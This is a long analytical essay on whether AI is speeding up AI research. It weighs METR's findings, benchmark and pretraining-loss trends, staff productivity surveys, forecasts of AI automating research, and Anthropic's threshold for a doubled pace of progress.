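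Nostalgebraist splits this trend by company and finds that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals and set the industry's pace. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate until late 2025, when their slope also suddenly doubled, with a roughly straight line before and after. If reasoning had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, but each company has had only one doubling. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later.

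Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. So a doubling of this size can happen without much help from AI. The theory also explains why METR's figure is lower, at 1.4, when it includes every developer. If OpenAI had already sped up by October 2025, its models would have made the earlier trend steeper and the later change smaller.

An industry's overall trend can change even when no company's does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, although neither company is growing faster than before. Similarly, the top ECI score starts to rise faster when the lead passes to a company whose scores were already rising faster.

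Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the scores of its models began rising faster. nostalgebraist's theory therefore works only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training later in the year, which is possible but not publicly known. Part of the theory is also compatible with METR's account, which already allows a large role for other factors in late 2025. The two accounts still differ on what has kept the slope high during 2026.

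Several kinds of data could separate the two explanations:

- **Reinforcement learning compute by date.** If Anthropic's scores sped up when this compute did, in the same proportion as at OpenAI, the delayed step would explain most of the change. METR saw figures of this sort, but they are not public.
- **A second break at OpenAI.** OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents. If agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have accelerated again in 2026, on top of its 2024 step.
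- **The slope from here on.** A single step leaves a straight line. If AI's help is the cause, the slope should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless a bottleneck holds it down.
- **Progress in work that reinforcement learning doesn't touch.** The delayed step would speed up benchmark scores but not, for example, the first stage of training.

A company could get a clearer answer by randomly choosing some research teams to receive its newest model a few months before the others, then comparing what the teams achieve. No AI company has published such a trial, and delaying access for some teams would slow a company's progress somewhat.

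### Discoveries that outsiders can count

Anthropic's redactions matter less for discoveries that anyone can look up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms and looks for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

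The clearest change is in security vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into software. Far more of them appeared in just part of 2026 than in all of 2025.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

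AI clearly found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but most of the new Microsoft and Firefox entries don't credit AI. Many of the extra flaws are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws that carry an AI label have the lowest severity rating. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly than the number found, though attacks often come months after a flaw is found.

In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 a month to 743. But people can write more papers without discovering more. Solutions to famous open problems measure discovery more directly, but there are too few of them to show a reliable trend. The note found three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and described this as weak evidence of acceleration.

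The third group matters most for AI research, because it consists of attempts to make algorithms more efficient. METR followed seven such series and found a clear acceleration in none of them:

- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and none of that gain came from AI.
- The mathematical solver Gurobi gained 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent in its last four annual releases.
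- In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record by about 23 per cent. Earlier records had fallen by similar amounts.
- In the contest to train NanoGPT, AI has made five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. Progress there has been steadier since September 2025, perhaps because people used AI without mentioning it.

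Cunningham and Rush call this something of a puzzle, because at the start of the year researchers had reported using AI to set records cheaply on several optimisation problems. One possible reason is that people have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws and much less on using it to speed up public algorithms. Many of the records for these algorithms also took experts years of work and may leave little room for improvement.

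AI companies have a strong motive to spend money on optimisation and keep the results private. Anthropic also limits its public models' usefulness for building advanced language models. The public record is therefore poor evidence about what happens inside a leading company, but it counts against the idea that AI speeds up every field whose results a computer can check. By August, AI had barely changed the progress of chess programs, solvers and small training runs, although all three have clear scores.

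### The break in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of pretraining, which reinforcement learning hardly affects. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The model's loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

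Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures on the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. He wanted to encourage companies to base shared safety standards on these figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the urgency outweighed the downside of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

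Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between four and ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

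Loss would normally fall more and more slowly. It has a floor, because part of any text is unpredictable. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold rise in compute removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to that floor, so each rise lowers loss by less than the one before. A sudden steepening therefore needs an explanation. OpenAI could have trained much larger models, found much better methods, or finished delayed work. The better methods could have come from AI's help or from human research alone.

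gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment, makes the case for held-up work. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was also common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before. Once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and use the extra compute that had become available in the meantime. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs last three or four months, so OpenAI would have had time for more than one step up in size during 2026. Gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

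Such a delay could produce the whole break. Suppose a company's research advances at a steady pace throughout, but its models improve for two years and then show no progress for two more. In the next six months, it releases the two missing years of progress together with half a year of new progress. Its models have then gained two and a half years of progress in half a year, which is five times the true pace of research. An analyst who compared this with the average over the previous four years would find a tenfold acceleration, because the two years without visible progress halve that average.

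A real stall would be less complete, but the example covers METR's whole range of four to ten, so the size of the break is almost no evidence about how much AI helped. Later data will be a better test, because a company can catch up only once. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the delay cannot be the main explanation.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in benchmarks

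Anthropic's data help to tell these explanations apart, because its loss had no such stall. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the curves can't be compared directly.

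This supports gw's account of OpenAI, since the company with the flatter curve had the sharper break. It is also weak evidence against the view that Anthropic's acceleration came only from a late start in reasoning training, because that would not have changed the trend in pretraining loss. Something else probably improved too, but larger models or human ideas could explain that as easily as help from AI.

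METR finds no break in early 2026 in either of two benchmark indexes, the ECI and its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which it used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Better prediction of text usually goes with greater ability, so a sevenfold change in prediction with no change in ability looks odd.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training. Techkoll reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores while hardly changing loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 points a year, that 22-point gap is about a year and a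 half of progress.

On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation along these lines, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in the quality of the base model and in how well they use extra output, the tokens a model writes as it works towards an answer. Improving either raises benchmark scores, because the ECI and MCI let a model write at length, but only a better base model lowers pretraining loss. OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two over time.

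For example, suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025 OpenAI might have gained 13 of those points from longer and better reasoning and 2 from better base models. If in 2026 it gained 3 from reasoning and 12 from base models, loss would fall about six times as fast while the index kept rising at the same rate. The two records therefore need not conflict, though these numbers are invented and METR calls the explanation only a possible one.

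If the explanation is right, neither measure is enough on its own to track AI progress. A company's loss curve can break when its overall progress hasn't changed, and a company focused entirely on reinforcement learning can advance quickly with no change in loss. The missing break is also some evidence against the claim that coding agents have doubled the pace of AI research generally. OpenAI's use of agents grew enormously during 2026, but the benchmark indexes so far show no corresponding second step.

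### What a doubled pace would imply

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if METR is right and AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, an intelligence explosion after full automation is somewhat more likely. People often take such a speedup only as a sign that full automation is closer. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages to show why it also affects what happens afterward.

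In the first stage, better models supply more research labour. Davidson raises his estimate of this effect a good deal, because Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress and he would not have expected that rise to add nearly so much labour.

A shortage of compute would hold progress back at the second stage, where extra labour turns into extra research effort. Training compute at Anthropic grew no faster than before, yet the pace of progress doubled. That counts against the most extreme view, that more labour hardly helps without more chips. It doesn't test the moderate view that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, because a doubling is still below that limit.

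The formula for labour and compute from an earlier section makes this more exact. If compute had driven half of earlier progress and kept growing at its old rate, the pace of software progress would have to triple for the overall pace to double. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of that increase, software would have progressed at 1.4 times its old pace without AI, so AI made software progress about 2.1 times as fast. The table shows how much research labour AI would have to add to produce that speed-up, as a multiple of the labour available without AI. As before, α is the weight on compute, and a lower ρ makes compute harder to replace.

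| ρ | Labour needed, α = ½ | Labour needed, α = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 times | 9.3 times |
| −0.2 | 5 times | 14 times |
| −0.4 | 6.1 times | 40 times |
| −1 | impossible | impossible |

If ρ is −1, the pace can't double, however much labour is added. A ρ of −0.4, the value that led Epoch AI to expect an explosion to fizzle, is still possible. With equal weights, it requires only about 40 per cent more labour for a doubling than a ρ of 0 does. A doubling is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the optimistic and pessimistic values, which differ mainly in how far the pace can rise later. If the true acceleration was only 1.3-fold, at the low end of what METR would have found unsurprising, even a ρ of −1 would fit.

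In the third stage, research effort produces better models. If factors other than AI caused some of the acceleration, progress may have become easier than Davidson thought, so he raises his estimate of this stage slightly. He argues that people who doubt the first stage should raise their estimates more, because something must explain the faster progress unless inputs such as hiring or compute for experiments also sped up.

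That holds for the period Davidson describes but less well for a forecast. If nostalgebraist is right, a single discovery, reasoning training, sped up each company's progress once. One very productive idea is not evidence that the next will be easier to find. It might even mean researchers have used up the best opportunity of its kind.

The doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's human workforce and compute both kept growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would slow the company over the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson notes that some algorithms help only at larger scales, so progress might slow sharply if compute stopped growing.

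Even a doubling caused entirely by AI would be consistent with a takeoff that fizzles. Progress can surge for a while when returns to research effort are below 1, and at first such a surge looks like the start of an explosion. Davidson calls the new evidence far from overwhelming and thinks it "could still go either way". A second doubling at Anthropic, with compute and staff growing no faster than before, would be much harder to explain without strong feedback, especially if OpenAI's benchmark scores began rising faster at the same time.

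## How to estimate the distance still to go

Knowing the precise pace of AI progress wouldn't be enough to work out how far AI still has to go. People often describe that distance as a fraction, such as "halfway to full automation". The fraction depends on the starting point, the end point and the scale, and changing any of them can change it enormously.

### One day, many fractions

In Chan and colleagues' 17-month timetable, software efficiency doubles nine times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. When the first doubling ends, 26 per cent of the time has passed, but only 11 per cent of the doublings are complete. Efficiency has risen from 1 to 2 on its way to 512, which is just 0.2 per cent of the total rise.

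The table shows how the fractions for that same day change with the starting point and the end point.

| Period counted | Time passed | Doublings completed | Total rise completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine doublings | 26% | 11% | 0.2% |
| The same nine, plus nine earlier ones of 4.5 months each | 78% | 56% | 0.4% |
| Eighteen doublings from the original start, each still 76% as long as the last | 24% | 6% | 0.0004% |

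Measuring from an earlier start makes the end look much closer. Moving the end nine doublings further away barely changes the share of time, because the extra doublings take only about six weeks in total.

Doublings are the easiest of these scales to use as progress happens, because an analyst can count them without knowing the future. Converting them into time still requires forecasting the pace. After the first doubling on this path, eight remain. An analyst who allowed 4.5 months for each would expect them to take three years, but they take less than 13 months.

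### How much of the research AI does

The most direct approach is to measure the share of AI R&D that AI already does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed tracking this share, along with its oversight of AI agents and its use of compute.

IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude examined how people and AI do each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

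In August 2026, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude's share of the code is much higher. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. An earlier article in The Decoder gave the figure as over 90 per cent in its headline but as over 80 per cent of production code in its text. In its August risk report, Anthropic said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

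AI's role in writing code differs so much from its role in leading research because writing code is only part of research. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may look so fast partly because of where Anthropic set the threshold between levels. If many tasks had been moving gradually through the "collaborates" level and reached the next one at about the same time, Claude's share would have jumped even if Claude was improving steadily.

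Two data points also fit almost any forecast. If the February figure was 1 per cent, Claude's share would develop as follows:

- If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 100 per cent around the start of November 2026.
- If it followed an S-curve, with the odds that Claude leads a task multiplying at a constant rate, it would reach 99 per cent around June 2027.
- If it rose in a straight line, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028.

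METR's findings in October rule out the fastest of these. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Even at 100 per cent, people would still supervise every task. Because the work left to people limits how fast AI research can go, automating the last few per cent could matter more than automating everything before it.

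The percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. Choosing the next big training run may take only an afternoon but matter more than a month of programming. Another weakness is that one Claude model rates another's work, although Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these figures.

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold, but this is even harder to turn into an estimate of the distance still to go. Outsiders don't know the starting share, so they can't tell whether it rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

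### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, which avoids the problem of weighting them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on each problem. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took them about eight hours. GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take about three hours.

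METR's tasks are becoming too short to measure the horizons of the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. To find where an AI's success rate falls below a given level, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails. If the AI can do nearly all the tasks, the test gives only a minimum for its horizon. Longer tasks are expensive to add because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. With only a few long tasks, one or two lucky successes can also change the estimate a great deal.

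The future growth rate is uncertain too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and companies can no longer expand it quickly by moving compute from other uses.

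Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to automate AI research. The table shows how long it would take to get from a horizon of 16 hours to two possible end points.

| End point | At tenfold growth a year | At threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month of full-time work (about 167 hours) | 12 months | 26 months |
| One year of full-time work (about 2,000 hours) | 25 months | 53 months |

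The choice of end point matters about as much as the growth rate. A one-year horizon might be unnecessary if researchers can divide long projects into short tasks, or not enough if AI still can't judge which projects are worth doing.

### Scores for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, with each area worth 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

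OpenAI released these models 29 months apart, so a straight line through the two scores would reach 100 per cent in early 2029, but there is little reason to expect progress to be that steady. GPT-5 scored close to zero for storing long-term memories, and a single discovery could fix this quickly or the problem could last for years. The equal weights are also a convention, and don't measure how much each ability matters or how hard it is to achieve.

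A score of 100 per cent is also a poor marker of a takeoff. A well-educated adult usually can't do leading AI research, so an AI could reach that score and still be unable to automate it. AI might also automate most AI research while doing badly in areas that have little to do with it, such as understanding speech.

### Milestones and expert dates

Some forecasters avoid percentages and estimate when AI will reach a particular milestone. For example, the AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. This is easier to picture than 57 per cent of general intelligence, but it doesn't measure how close AI is before the milestone is reached. At Anthropic, Claude already writes over 90 per cent of the code. That may or may not be close to an Automated Coder, depending on whether coding includes specifying the code, reviewing it and fixing failed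 attempts.

AI companies set milestones too. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates about a 30 per cent chance that a company will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027. This forecast is about what a company will announce, so it depends on how the company tests its models and interprets its own threshold.

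Other forecasts use different milestones. METR's *Notes* include a simple model by Thomas Kwa in which AI does 99 per cent of AI R&D by about 2032. Cunningham and colleagues quote a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about AI that could build its own successor. The Free Press Journal reported a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Digg reported one by his co-founder, Shane Legg.

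| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI R&D | About 2032 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without human help | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% chance before 2028, provisionally 65% |

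These dates differ partly because they refer to different events. Legg's minimal AGI is a lower bar than Hassabis's AGI. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An AI could fail this test and still automate most of the work at an AI company.

None of the four forecasts gives a date for AI far beyond human experts. That date would also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. An expert's date is hard to update, because experts rarely say which measurement would change it.

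### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach in the paper they first released in July 2026 and revised in September. Instead of measuring how far AI has come, they ask whether the feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities together, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is above 1:

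1. **The return to research.** This is r again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a value of 1.
2. **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort from a gain of one point on the ECI. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points.

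Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 points, which together raise research effort by roughly the same factor. That is just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

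To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains and because research depends on more than labour.

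But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the gain per point. If engineers became 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and reached four times by the end of the last eight, the recent gain would be 13 per cent per point, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, but a more recent report doesn't clearly show this. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff now say informally that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. If Anthropic's index rose by 14 points between April and October, which is roughly its recent pace, the increase from fourfold to 12-fold is about 8 per cent per point.

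The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for all stages of training combined. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 per cent, so the same evidence would suggest that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Research effort may also have grown faster in the period that the newer, tenfold estimate covers, which would push the threshold back up. In its note on the paper, METR calls these estimates "very loose".

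Better data from AI companies could narrow this range a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best evidence on how better AI affects research would be a randomised trial of how much a slightly more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

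AI could cross a threshold of this kind without any obvious change, because the threshold is not a level of ability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1.

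### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic's safety policy uses the overall pace of progress, which is easier to observe. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

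In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. After METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it.

The disagreement may arise partly because current progress can be compared either with its pace before AI contributed much or with the pace it would have now without AI. Suppose Anthropic's progress has doubled since before AI contributed much, and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI, progress would now be 1.2 times as fast as it was then, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than double.

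The choice of baseline period matters too. The 90 per cent acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024 came much too early for coding agents to have caused it. A company that compared its current pace with its pace before that change could come close to the threshold with hardly any help from AI. Using the fastest earlier rate avoids this problem, but only if the company had already benefited from reasoning training when it set the baseline. If Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI, Anthropic's baseline is too low.

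Crossing the threshold is a reasonable trigger for stronger precautions. It is much less useful for estimating how far away a fast takeoff is, because a doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra starts from how much AI must already be helping researchers and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

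AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more compute. Cotra estimates that to double the overall pace, AI must make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up in research labour today at perhaps tenfold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff report.

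Others disagree about how much labour a doubling requires. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would need to work about five times as fast, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times what it saw with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic was right, a 12-fold speed-up can't explain most of the doubling that METR measured.

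The next step is to assume that faster research makes AI still better at research. In a simple version, AI progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each further year's worth of progress at the old rate. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and so on, so any amount of progress would take less than a year. This is Solomonoff's series again, and the total time depends heavily on how much progress each doubling takes. If a doubling takes two years' worth of progress instead of one, the limit is two years.

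In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each year's worth doubled the pace, the curve should have become visibly steeper during that year. The public scores look more like a single step up followed by a straight line, although there are too few models to rule out a gentle curve. Cotra's own argument helps explain why a growing contribution from AI might produce steady progress instead of compounding progress. The extra help may only just be making up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

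Further doublings would also need much more labour. The table uses Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. It also assumes that compute drove half of earlier progress and keeps growing at its old rate, and it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace, compared with the old pace | Pace of algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
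| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times |

Going from a doubled pace to a fourfold one takes more than five times as much labour as the first doubling required. Better AI might supply that labour, since companies can run many copies of it. But if compute is harder to replace, the extrapolation fails. With the ρ of −0.4 that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing and equal weights on labour and compute, algorithms can never improve more than 5.7 times as fast as before, however much labour is added. The overall pace then cannot exceed about 3.3 times the old one.

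The extrapolation also needs an end point. Suppose AI progresses at twice the old pace for six months and four times the old pace for the next six. It would then make three years' worth of progress in a year. That is enough to reach superintelligence only if superintelligence is no more than three years away at the old pace. Anthropic's index can't show whether it is, because no score on it corresponds to AI far beyond human experts in every field.

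## Why estimates of one's own progress are hard to calibrate

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many predictions with clear outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave ten independent events a 70 per cent chance would still see six or fewer of them happen about a third of the time. With a hundred such events, between 61 and 79 would usually happen, a range narrow enough to reveal a large bias.

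A takeoff can happen only once. Suppose one person gives it a 60 per cent chance of starting before 2030 and another gives it 20 per cent. If it does, that is some evidence that the first person understood the situation better, because they assigned three times as much probability to what happened. But a single outcome can't show that 60 per cent was the right number.

METR's best-known experiment gives a reason to doubt that people who work with AI every day know how much it helps them, even though judging the present ought to be easier than predicting the future. A company's forecast could be wrong if it relies on their answers.

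### Developers who felt faster and worked more slowly

Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. At those rates, a task that would take an hour without AI would take roughly 71 minutes with it, but the developer would estimate 48.

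The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools are far better now. The error in self-assessment may stay relevant for longer, though Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to staff at Anthropic.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives the results of both trials.

| Trial and group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
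|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial understated the gain because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours, because it would be too painful if METR assigned it to the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

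This kind of selection can hide even a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect, even though AI saves a quarter of the time overall.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence that the experiment may understate how much AI speeds developers up. The overall speed-up was 6 per cent, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks they never submitted were mostly of that kind, the average is too low. Nobody can say by how much, because those tasks were not timed.

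Task times have also become less reliable. Developers now start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so they struggle to report how long either took. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the trial method "now unreliable".

METR is considering several replacements, each with a drawback. It could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even fewer would volunteer. It could set fixed tasks, but then it would learn less about the work developers choose for themselves. It could also run short, intensive trials at higher pay, which might persuade people to comply but wouldn't cover months of research. As AI improves, it will get harder to find anyone willing to work without it.

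### What staff say about their own speed

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that staff who used its models heavily gave estimates of their speed-up with a median of 2× and a mean above 3×. Estimates of the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. In February 2026, Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20 per cent.

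Amodei and the staff could both be right, because the employees were describing their own output, whereas Amodei seems to have meant the company's overall progress. But their figures are far enough apart that forecasts based on them would be very different.

METR (2026) also asked technical workers how much AI changed the value of their work. They estimated 2× for March 2026, recalled 1.3× for March 2025 and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The recalled figure is also suspect, because March 2025 was during the period when METR measured a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than time.

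METR's most detailed criticism of a staff survey concerns a different question that Anthropic asked. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic relied heavily on the answers because the model had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomy. In its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to several parts of the method:

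- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50 per cent chance. If all 16 people had privately thought the chance was 40 per cent, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.
- The survey told staff that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
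- Five people first gave more worrying answers, and Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. Mistakes in the other direction went uncorrected.

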